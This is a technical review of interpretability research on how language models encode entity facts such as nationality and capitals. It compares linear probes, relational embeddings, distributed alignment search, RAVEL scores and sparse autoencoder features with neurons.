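Suppose an activation is 3*f* + 0.5*c* + *r*, where *f* is the direction for France, *c* is the direction for China and *r* is the rest of the activation. Swapping the first two coefficients gives 0.5*f* + 3*c* + *r*. The same swap was made at every position, across a band of middle layers, in prompts about the capital of France, the language most people there speak and the continent it is on. The model gave the answer for China each time.

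The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 swaps in all. The new answer came first in 76 cases (40%), and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector before the edit, as one would expect if the model was relying on another representation in those cases.

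These prompts name the country, so they don't test whether the vector for a person carries a nationality that the model uses. Prompts with an unstated intermediate step come closer to testing this. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

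The lens vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would be weak evidence that the model uses intermediate steps. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answers directly. The concept swaps took effect earlier in the layers, by a median of about 17%, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer.

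They also compared the lens with ordinary averages of the model's vectors. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the vectors from prompts that implied it and subtracted the mean over all concepts. They then split the resulting direction into a part that up to 25 lens vectors could reconstruct and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also held the lens part at its original value, so that later layers could not restore the concept there, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6%. A probe that had found the remainder would have read the concept correctly, even though the remainder had little effect of its own on the answer.

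The model may also use the same readable information for one task and not for another. The researchers took eight passages whose language was clear but never stated, and swapped the lens vectors for that language and another, such as Spanish and French. After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the Spanish passage. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in both tasks.

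Gurnee and colleagues give a single example involving nationality, taken from ordinary text. The model's prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and when they removed the ten strongest lens vectors at that point, the prediction became more generic but was still plausible. They also list one-step factual recall among the tasks that can work without the lens directions, so a direct question about someone's nationality may not depend on those directions. The basic lens works only for concepts that are single tokens, so it covers "France" but not "President of France".

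### Predicting the model's own answers

Most probes learn the true answer, even if the model would get it wrong. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer instead. The probe sees only the vector for a sentence, without the question. Its target is the set of probabilities *p* that the model gives to the possible answers when it does see the question. If the probe's own probabilities are *q*, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

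Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

which is zero only when the two agree completely. If the model gives "yes" 90% and the probe gives it 60%, their top answers match, so a measure like faithfulness would count this as a full success. The divergence is about 0.23 with natural logarithms.

Valer and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on the language, tense, subjectivity and truth of sentences, not on facts about people. Tense was close to perfectly linear in Llama (a divergence of about 0.02) and less so in Gemma (0.23). The probe's F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top answers match, was above 0.9 for tense and truth in Llama. For language, it was 0.98 in Llama but only 0.62 in Gemma. An LRE built for the same purpose came close to the trained probe only for truth. Valer and colleagues conclude that LREs miss some linear structure, though some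 of the LRE's failures occurred because the two methods needed different prompts.

In Llama, the probe predicted answers about language and tense well even in early layers, while its scores for subjectivity and truth peaked in the middle layers. Wording mattered more in Gemma. Asking about a sentence's language in Spanish or Italian instead of English or Chinese lowered Gemma's score by 12.5 points on average, whereas in Llama only Italian had an effect, of 6.7 points. When the answers to the truth question changed between True/False, Valid/Invalid and Yes/No, Llama's scores hardly changed, while Gemma's varied considerably, especially in early layers. If the vector held one truth value used for every question, wording should matter little, as it does in Llama.

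When asked about subjectivity, Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence. A probe with zero weights also gives the same output for every sentence, so it can match Gemma's answers without using the activations, and a low divergence is not evidence that the probe has read anything from them. Valer and colleagues therefore measure how close the model's answers are to constant, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma scored 0.91 on subjectivity.

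Llama judged subjectivity no better than a constant guess would, but the probe could predict many of Llama's wrong answers. The probe is therefore tied more closely to the model's behaviour than a probe trained on true labels would be. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody has changed the vector and observed the result.

### Models that behave identically

Two models could give the same probabilities for every text and still differ inside. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, asked whether linear structure has to be the same in both. They write the probability of the next token *y* after the text *x* as proportional to

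exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*))

where *f*(*x*) is the final-layer vector and *g*(*y*) is the scoring matrix's row for that token. Only the dot products matter. We can therefore multiply every *f* by an invertible matrix *A*, and every *g* by the inverse of its transpose, without changing any probability. This can turn perpendicular directions into overlapping ones, but anything that a linear map could read before, another linear map can read afterwards.

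Suppose we add a coordinate to *f* and set the matching coordinate of every row *g* to zero. The outputs don't depend on the new coordinate, so it can contain anything. In one model it could record the nationality of the last person mentioned, and in another it could be random. A probe would find nationality in the first model and perhaps not in the second, although the two behave identically.

Marconato and colleagues prove that two models with the same output probabilities can differ only by an invertible linear map, once we discard the parts of *f* and *g* that don't affect the dot products. This holds even if the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. If a relation is linear in one model, and the directions involved all lie in the part that affects the outputs, it is linear in every such model. If some of the directions lie outside that part, the theorem doesn't guarantee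 this. When the vectors and the differences between token rows both span the whole space, there is nothing to discard, so the relation is linear in all of the models with that number of dimensions or in none of them.

The theorem applies to final-layer vectors, while most of the evidence about people comes from the middle layers. It also requires identical probabilities and the same vocabulary, which separately trained models won't have exactly. Nor does it explain why linear structure appears. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers regularly find some kinds of parallel structure that the theorem doesn't guarantee, so the architecture or the training process must favour them.

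Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear methods work because of the transformer's architecture. Attention heads and the scoring matrix read the stream through matrices, so any attribute they extract must lie in a fixed subspace that doesn't depend on the sentence. The mathematical argument is close to true by definition, since it assumes that the attribute is linearly readable. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output layer on modular division. It reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%, though the probe also succeeded with some other random seeds. So a network can use information that no linear probe finds, but an ordinary language model has less opportunity to do so because its output layer is linear.

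They also compared the vector for "France" with the vectors for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of the attention heads of LLaMA3-8B, country names were more similar to descriptions of the same country than to descriptions of others. That supports a shared direction for each country, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model uses that direction, because it doesn't involve changing the vectors.

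### Edits that wake a dormant pathway

Even a successful edit can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that changing a vector along one direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose a subject vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Americans and −1 for French people, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 for everyone. The model gets nationality in some other way. A researcher replaces the part of a French person's vector that lies along (1, 1) with the same part of an American's. This part is (−½, −½) for the French person, at (−1, 0), and (½, ½) for the American, at (1, 0), so the swap moves the French person's vector to (0, 1). The later layers respond to the second coordinate, which is now 1 instead of its usual 0, and the answer may change to "American".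 The researcher would conclude that the model keeps nationality along (1, 1), although neither coordinate plays any part in its normal answers.

The remedy is to test each coordinate separately. Swapping only the first has no effect because the model doesn't use it, and neither does swapping only the second, because its value is the same for everyone. The effect appears only when the edit is made along a direction that combines the two.

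In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept as correct. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The dispute is partly about what counts as a good explanation. If a model spreads an attribute over many neurons, a direction can describe the attribute well even if later layers ignore some of the direction's components.

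A version of the objection also applies to the LRE edit. In the example, only the second coordinate affects the output, so *W* responds only to that coordinate. But Hernandez and colleagues calculate the edit from the real outputs *o* and *o*′, which differ because of the other route. The formula therefore pushes the second coordinate until the answer changes, and the edit succeeds through a pathway that is normally inactive. The LRE's own predictions would reveal the problem. Since the second coordinate is always 0, the LRE would predict the same answer for every person, and its faithfulness would be poor. A successful edit is therefore much better evidence when the same map is also faithful, as it is for capitals and sports. The evidence is weaker for occupation, where faithfulness is only 0.41 to 0.46.

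The concern about dormant pathways is also weaker for swaps made with the Jacobian lens. These swaps worked best for concepts that were already strongly present along their lens vectors before the edit, and there would be no reason to expect that if the swaps worked through a dormant pathway.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Some researchers start from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, for example that it first finds a person's country and then that country's capital. They train an *alignment map*, which translates the model's vectors into the algorithm's variables and back. They then use the map to swap the value of one variable between two inputs. If the model's answers change as they would under that algorithm, the researchers count this as support for the hypothesis.

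The strength of that support depends on how flexible the map is. As long as every input produces a different vector, a sufficiently powerful function can recognise the input and return any variable. To carry out a swap, it can then write the vector that the model would have produced for an input with the desired answer. With such a map, the swap can succeed for almost any hypothesis. Hewitt and Liang made the same point about reading alone when they noted that, given enough data, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from vectors that preserve the input.

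In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can align any neural network with any algorithm. In one experiment, their nonlinear maps scored perfectly on a language task with randomly initialised models, which can't do the task.

Nearly all the work on facts about people requires the map to be linear, which removes most of this freedom. But a good fit then can't show that linear maps are the right ones to use, because the researcher never allowed any others. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be. A practical check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained model, much as Hewitt and Liang fitted theirs to random labels. If the map succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is not evidence about what training put into the vectors.

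## Neurons, learned features and subspaces tested on the same facts

Entity cells did well in Qwen2.5-7B and linear maps did well in GPT-J, but these results can't show which unit describes a fact better because they come from different models and different facts. A few researchers have compared the units on the same facts, but their results conflict, partly because they don't all define "neuron" the same way.

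### One neuron or many

A probe limited to one MLP neuron tests whether that neuron alone represents a fact, while a probe on a whole layer tests whether any direction in the space of neuron activations does. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) covered the range between these with *k*-sparse probes, which give a nonzero weight to at most *k* neurons.

Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 of them, which makes about 134 million possible pairs. The simplest shortcut ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the property. Another trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains, and repeats until one is left. The shortcuts that Gurnee and colleagues compared directly, including the simplest, gave very similar results.

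"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models. The facts about people were sex, whether the person is alive, occupation (one of six, including politician), an athlete's sport, and political party (Democratic or Republican). Each example was a passage of real text ending in a person's name, and the probes read the activations at the surname.

Averaged over all properties and models, the simplest method of ranking neurons gave an F1 score of 0.83 with one neuron and 0.89 with eight, compared with 0.57 and 0.76 for random neurons. These averages include easy properties such as capital letters. Gurnee and colleagues show the scores for facts about people only in graphs, but they report that larger models tend to need fewer neurons, and that a single neuron represents such a fact only once the model is big enough. They found single neurons for a person's sex,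 for whether the person is alive and for particular sports.

The sport neurons are less specific than they first looked. They respond to almost anything about a sport, including its players' names, and the one for ice hockey seems to be a neuron for Canada. The politician probes may have a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a dataset of only people's names can't distinguish a politician neuron from one that responds to politics in general, and the examples in their own occupation data all end in people's names. The text before the name may also reveal the occupation, for example by including "Senator", in which case the model can identify a politician without a stored fact.

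The model also probably does not depend on these neurons. Switching off single neurons hardly affected how well it classified people by sex, occupation or whether they were alive. Either earlier layers had already computed the fact, or other neurons perform the same function.

A poor score for one neuron is not clear evidence against the neuron view, though. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model has one clean neuron each for being alive, being female and being a soccer player. A one-neuron probe for living female soccer players will then fail, but a three-neuron probe will succeed.

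### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

A unit for nationality should change a person's nationality and nothing else. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark around this requirement. To test a proposed unit for a city's country, one would:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the vector at "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of". At "Paris", replace only the part of the vector that belongs to the proposed unit with the same part of Tokyo's vector. The model should answer "Japan".
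3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

The *Cause* score is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the second entity's value. The *Iso* (isolation) score is the share of swaps after which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score, Disentangle, is the mean of the two.

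Suppose a unit gives the new country in 7 out of 10 swaps, leaves the language unchanged in 9 out of 10 and leaves the continent unchanged in 5 out of 10. Its Cause score is 0.7 and its Iso score is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, so its final score, the average of the two, is also 0.7. A unit that does nothing has a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of about 1, so the baseline final score is about 0.5.

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Its closest attribute to nationality is the laureates' country of birth, and it doesn't cover political office.

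### How distributed alignment search finds a subspace

Huang and colleagues compared SAE features, subspaces and what they call neurons. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

Copying coordinates can fail where copying a subspace succeeds, as with the four people from the opening section. The sum of their two coordinates gives nationality, and the difference gives office. Suppose we want to make the American president (2, 0) French by copying something from the French non-president (−2, 0). Copying the first coordinate gives (−2, 0), which makes him French but also changes his office, so Cause is 1 and Iso is 0. Copying the second coordinate changes nothing, so Cause is 0 and Iso is 1. Both choices score 0.5, and copying coordinates cannot produce the result we want, the French president at (0, −2).

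*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, can swap along any direction. If *h* is the original vector, *s* is the one to copy from, and the rows of *R* are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new vector is

*h*′ = *h* + *R*ᵀ*R*(*s* − *h*)

With the single direction (1, 1)/√2, the change is (−2, −2) and the American president lands exactly on (0, −2).

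To find that direction, DAS starts with random ones, makes the swap, runs the rest of the model and measures the probability of the desired answer. Gradient descent then adjusts *R* to raise that probability, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The experimenter has to set the number of directions, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it. Ordinary DAS rewards only the change in the target attribute. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also penalises changes in other attributes.

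Huang and colleagues similarly chose the coordinates by training a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate that sets how much of it to copy. Training gradually pushes these numbers to 0 or 1. Their method for choosing SAE features was less suited to the test, because it relied on a classifier that predicts the attribute and didn't use the results of swaps.

The table gives the results for Llama2-7B, in per cent, on entities absent from the training data. The overall score is the average across all five entity types.

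| Unit | Overall score | City's country: Cause | City's country: Iso | Laureate's country of birth: Cause | Laureate's country of birth: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 48.6 | 70 | 40 | 49 | 40 |
| Subspace from a probe | 48.8 | 56 | 38 | 9 | 68 |
| Stream coordinates | 52.2 | 71 | 45 | 32 | 62 |
| Stream coordinates, multi-task | 53.7 | 73 | 59 | 36 | 67 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 84 | 30 | 25 | 81 |
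| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 66 | 83 | 28 | 89 |

Multi-task DAS scores best of these, but the SAE features and the probe's subspace score about the same as leaving the model unchanged. The probe's result for laureates illustrates the difference between what a probe can read from a layer and what the model uses. A linear probe on the same layer correctly identified the country of birth for 63% of new laureates, but swapping the subspace found by a related probe changed the model's answer only 9% of the time.

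Even DAS gets weak results on the laureates. Swaps with its multi-task version produced the new country 28% of the time for new laureates, but 73% of the time when the laureates were familiar and only the prompts were new. In that easier setting, a linear probe predicted every laureate attribute perfectly, including birth year, which it got right for only 1% of new laureates. Much of what looks like a subspace for country of birth may therefore be a fit to particular people. Similarly, in the original DAS paper, a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another decomposed into representations of the words' identities.

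Every supervised method that Huang and colleagues tried also had trouble changing a city's country without changing its language. They treat this as entanglement in the model, but it may instead reflect a reasonable inference. If Paris were in Japan, people there would probably speak Japanese, and a model that derives the language from the country would get a lower Iso score for that answer.

### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

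The mismatch in supervision made the first RAVEL comparison unfair to SAEs. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed it by training the same kind of mask for coordinates, SAE features and DAS. They tried to change a city's country while keeping its continent, and the reverse, using four public SAEs. These are the results for changing the country at layer 1, in per cent:

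| Unit | New country | Original continent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 |

At layer 5, the coordinates scored 73, the OpenAI SAE scored 70, and DAS scored 94. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to match even the coordinates.

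The tie at around 70 may be misleading. The mask copied 89% of the coordinates to change the country, but only 12% to change the continent. In the continent swaps, the country stayed the same 97% of the time, but the continent was right only 48% of the time. Copying nearly everything in the first case and nearly nothing in the second would give roughly these results, with the continent coming out right mainly when the two cities already share one. The OpenAI SAE's scores follow the same pattern. If this is the explanation, neither unit separated country from continent at all, much like the two choices of coordinate for the American president.

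The SAEs scored poorly partly because of reconstruction error. The experiment replaces the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction of it, and at layer 1 the Bloom SAE's reconstruction preserved only 56% of the model's knowledge of these cities, even before any features were swapped. That SAE could hardly have scored well with any choice of features. The OpenAI SAE preserved 95%, so reconstruction error doesn't explain its result.

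The high score for DAS also calls for caution. Only 40 cities had one-token names and a country and continent that GPT-2 knew. Chaudhary and Geiger split pairs of cities, rather than the cities themselves, into training and test sets, so the test contained no unfamiliar cities. With only 40 vectors in a 768-dimensional space, DAS could easily find a subspace that suits just those cities. The result shows that a suitable subspace exists for them, but not that it would work for others.

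### The case for features over neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, reached the opposite conclusion about SAE features. They compared them with knowledge neurons in Gemma-2, in the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using facts from the ParaRel dataset. They set the chosen units to zero and measured the relative fall in the probability of the right answer:

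(probability before − probability after) / probability before

Removing features from the residual stream after the MLP caused a fall of about 0.85, roughly 1.9 times as large as removing neurons did. Removing just one such feature caused a fall of about 0.6, around three times the effect of removing one neuron.

Features were also easier to describe. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict when each unit would be active and correlated its predictions with the real activations. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for features from the residual stream, four times the average for neurons.

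Another of their comparisons involves political office, at least indirectly, because "position held" is one of the five relations they chose. They collected the features and neurons associated with facts of those relations, then varied the share of such facts in the input from 0% to 100%. The features were nearly inactive at 0% and became more active as the share rose, while the neurons were active even at 0%. This shows that the features respond selectively to a group of relations, but not that any of them distinguishes a president from a senator. Some may respond to the wording of the prompts.

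Removing a feature unsurprisingly has a larger effect than removing a single neuron. A feature in the residual stream is a direction to which many neurons in many layers may have contributed, and removing it takes away all their contributions at once. Chen and colleagues also tested features from the MLP itself, which had about 90% of the effect of those from the stream, but one MLP feature can still combine many neurons. A fair comparison would remove enough neurons to match the change that removing a feature makes to the vector.

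Reconstruction error may also have made the features' effect look larger. Chen and colleagues describe setting features to zero, rebuilding the vector from the remaining ones and substituting it for the original. Unless they also used a rebuilt vector to measure the "before" probability, their estimate of the features' effect includes any damage from poor reconstruction. In Chaudhary and Geiger's test, the same damage makes the features look worse.

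### Why the two studies disagree

The set-ups differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Study | What "neuron" means | How neurons were chosen | How SAE features were chosen | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | MLP neuron | labels | not tested | the probe predicts the property |
| Huang and colleagues | stream coordinate | mask trained on swaps | classifier | one attribute changes, others stay |
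| Chaudhary and Geiger | stream coordinate | mask trained on swaps | mask trained on swaps | one attribute changes, the other stays |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neuron | search for knowledge neurons | high activation | the right answer becomes less likely |

The second column explains much of the confusion. Chaudhary and Geiger's result is not evidence for or against MLP neurons, because they didn't test any. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly refuse to call residual stream coordinates neurons, because the stream has no privileged basis.

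Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with RAVEL's, because SAE features can have larger effects than single MLP neurons and still be bad at changing one fact alone. Removing a unit that carries a city's country, continent and language together would make all three answers less likely, so the unit would do well in Chen and colleagues' test but fail RAVEL. Training large dictionaries encourages features that merge, for example, "American" with "president". Such a feature could also have large effects and be easy to describe without separating the two facts.

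### Newer SAEs on the same test

The scores above come from old models and early SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) includes RAVEL in a standard set of tests and uses a trained mask to choose the features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it on a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features and got 0.706. An SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reached 0.717 on the same model, with a Cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736. These SAEs separate attributes to some extent, since Cause and isolation are both fairly high, unlike the lopsided scores in GPT-2, but their scores are still far from the ideal of 1.

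Chanin found that the overall RAVEL score barely changes between runs with different random seeds, and that it is one of the few measures that can distinguish similar SAEs. He checked some other tests on artificial data whose true features he knew, but he could not do this for RAVEL because it needs a real language model.

Two changes to SAE training have not improved scores on RAVEL. The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduces feature splitting and absorption, but its RAVEL scores are comparable to those of ordinary SAEs. Perhaps the mask already makes up for these problems by selecting all the pieces of a split feature. The other change is to train SAEs "end to end", so that they preserve the model's predictions and not just its vectors. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports notably lower RAVEL scores for such SAEs, which agrees with the poor results of the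 two Apollo SAEs in GPT-2, which were also trained end to end.

The number of features the masks select also counts against the idea of one feature per attribute. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), masks trained on RAVEL attributes selected 2,828 features in a TopK SAE, 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 in an older ReLU design. More than half of the selected TopK features were active in fewer than eight of the contexts examined. That would fit a dictionary in which many features each cover a few entities, although the counts alone can't establish it.

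In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained masks to select coordinates and SAE features on other tasks, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. DAS did best overall, and SAE features were no better than coordinates. When they swapped the answer to easy science questions in Gemma-2, the average success rate over all layers was 88% for DAS, 82% for coordinates and 70% for SAE features. But at the best layer, coordinates reached 99% and DAS 94%, so a subspace is not always necessary. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods, but those gains are harder to interpret because a flexible enough map can make almost any hypothesis succeed.

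### SAE features as inputs to a probe

If SAE features match the model's own concepts, a probe trained on them should need fewer examples and be less affected by noisy ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They trained a linear probe on the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 features. They compared it with five standard methods that work directly on the model's vectors, including logistic regression.

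For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its score on test data. Adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. It also didn't improve the average when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression.

Some single features did very well. One ranked an Italian example above a non-Italian one 98.9% of the time, although its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". SAE probes did badly on some tasks, including identifying whether a historical figure was a politician, when the test examples changed. For the historical-figure tasks, this meant altering the names or using cartoon characters instead.

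An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this advantage by letting the SAE probe use every token in the text rather than just the last. The SAE probe then beat the ordinary last-token methods on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could also use every token, through a weighted average.

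SAE features could still be the model's units despite these results. An ordinary probe uses the full vector, whereas an SAE probe uses a lossy description of it, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the true units might help a probe only a little. Good probing scores are also weak evidence that SAE features are the model's units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normal SAEs with ones that had some weights frozen at random values. With five features per probe, the frozen SAEs scored within 3–8% of the normal ones.

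### How equal the contest has been

DAS has two advantages over SAEs. It learns from examples of the swaps it will be tested on, and it can learn a separate subspace for each attribute. An SAE learns without labels and has to work for all kinds of text. A trained mask closes only part of this gap, because it can choose among the SAE's directions but not adjust them.

DAS is much more flexible than a mask over the stream's coordinates. In Llama2-7B, the mask has 4,096 numbers to learn, while a DAS subspace with 512 directions has about two million, and Huang and colleagues found that 512 or even 2,048 directions worked best for most attributes. With that much freedom, a method might push new information into the model instead of finding what is there. *HyperDAS* (2025), which automates the search for where to intervene and achieved the best RAVEL results at the time, raises this concern about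 powerful methods, including its own. So DAS is best seen as an estimate of what a linear method can achieve when trained on the correct answers. Its lead over SAEs is evidence that SAE directions aren't the best ones for changing these attributes, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses the subspace DAS found.

Researchers searched MLP neurons less thoroughly than anything else in these tests. Chen and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons, but nobody in these comparisons trained a mask over MLP neurons to change one attribute and keep the others. Such a mask would have to cover several layers, because the neurons in a single layer control only what that layer adds to the residual stream at the name. It might do much better than the stream coordinates did, since Arora and colleagues found far smaller circuits when they made a similar switch to neuron activations.

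## Which facts can be read linearly and which cannot

Language models hold many facts that researchers have not managed to recover from a name's vector with a linear map. On OLMo-3-7B, a linear relational embedding (LRE) matches the model's answer for 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. On GPT-J, none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried scored above 6% for companies' chief executives, although the model outputs dozens of them correctly. Using other layers and other examples didn't help.

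Most relations fall between these extremes, and their scores vary a lot between models. The table compares Hernandez and colleagues' results for GPT-J with Rohweder and colleagues' results for OLMo-3-7B.

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Country of a city | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
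| Country of a landmark | 91 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Chief executive of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Some of the difference probably comes from the fitting, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the scaling factor separately for each relation. Still, it would be odd to call a relation nonlinear in general when it scores 0.36 in one model and 0.80 in another. That label fits the parent and chief executive relations better, because they score near zero in both models.

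### The number of possible answers

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations hardest to read linearly have the names of people or companies as answers. They suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

The number of answers can't be the whole reason, though. The 80 adjectives in the data have 79 different superlatives, and the LRE matches GPT-J on 93% of them. Each country also has a different capital, so the LRE has to produce capitals that were not among the eight examples used to build it, and it usually does. The residual stream isn't short of room either, since its 4,096 dimensions could give all 968 fathers perpendicular directions, although it has to hold many other things too.

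Shared first tokens don't explain the failure either. The score checks only the first token of an answer, and 58% of the fathers in the data have names that start with the same token as another father's. This should make it easier for the LRE to match the model by luck, but the two almost never match.

A high score is less impressive when there are few possible answers. The LRE for the continent of a landmark is 92% faithful on OLMo-3-7B, but Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that the answer is Antarctica for 74% of these landmarks. Most of the score could come from a map that always outputs "Antarctica".

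Rohweder and colleagues counted how many subjects share each answer in 28 relations. The average per relation ranges from 1 to 189, and its rank correlation with faithfulness is only 0.36.

### How often the training text mentions the fact

Merullo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. For 24 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' collection, they counted how often each subject and its object appeared together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They could reconstruct the OLMo training batches exactly, so for those models they also had counts at eight points during training.

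They judged the LREs mainly by causality, meaning how often edits based on them succeeded, because faithfulness can be misleading early in training. At that stage a model often gives the same answer to every prompt, and an LRE that does the same would look very faithful.

Causality correlated at 0.82 with the number of times the subject and object occurred together. The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter much when in training a relation reached this threshold. Some relations had passed it after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the training, and already had good LREs.

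A model can also answer correctly about rare facts that the LRE does not capture. OLMo-7B names a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the LRE edit works only 44% of the time. In the training data, a star and its constellation occur together about 21 times on average. Rarity may also be part of the reason that parents are hard to read linearly. Merullo and colleagues found only 48 mentions of Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, in the data they searched.

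But this evidence is correlational. Relations that come up often also tend to have famous subjects and fewer possible answers, and the researchers did not change the training text to separate these factors. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link on OLMo-3-7B, where the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer correlates with faithfulness at 0.46. The frequency of the answer alone correlates slightly more strongly, at 0.57. They used a different model, score and counting method, so the two results are compatible, but frequency seems to leave a good deal unexplained.

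Differences within a single relation are easier to interpret, because the question stays the same. Rohweder and colleagues tested the LRE for capitals on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model itself gave the right capital for all 22. The LRE got seven of the nine countries from the original data right, but only five of the 13 the researchers added, which appear less often in text. For some of the added countries, it gave a famous city with links to the country, such as Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco.

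### What a name evokes before any question

Rohweder and colleagues propose that whether a linear map can read a fact depends less on the relation than on the subject. They suggest that the map succeeds when the subject's vector already encodes the answer prominently, before any question is asked.

To test this, they built an *entity lens*. They put the subject into the neutral phrase "___ is known for" and take its vector *s* at a middle layer. They also take eight other subjects *sᵢ* of the same type, such as eight other countries, and calculate the Jacobian *Jᵢ* at each one with the same phrase. The lens has two versions:

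contrastive: mean of *Jᵢ*(*s* − *sᵢ*)

noncontrastive: mean of *Jᵢs*

The model's scoring matrix turns the result into a ranking of tokens. For Russia, the contrastive version tends to produce associations that set it apart from other countries, such as "vodka" and "Kremlin". The noncontrastive version can also produce "Europe".

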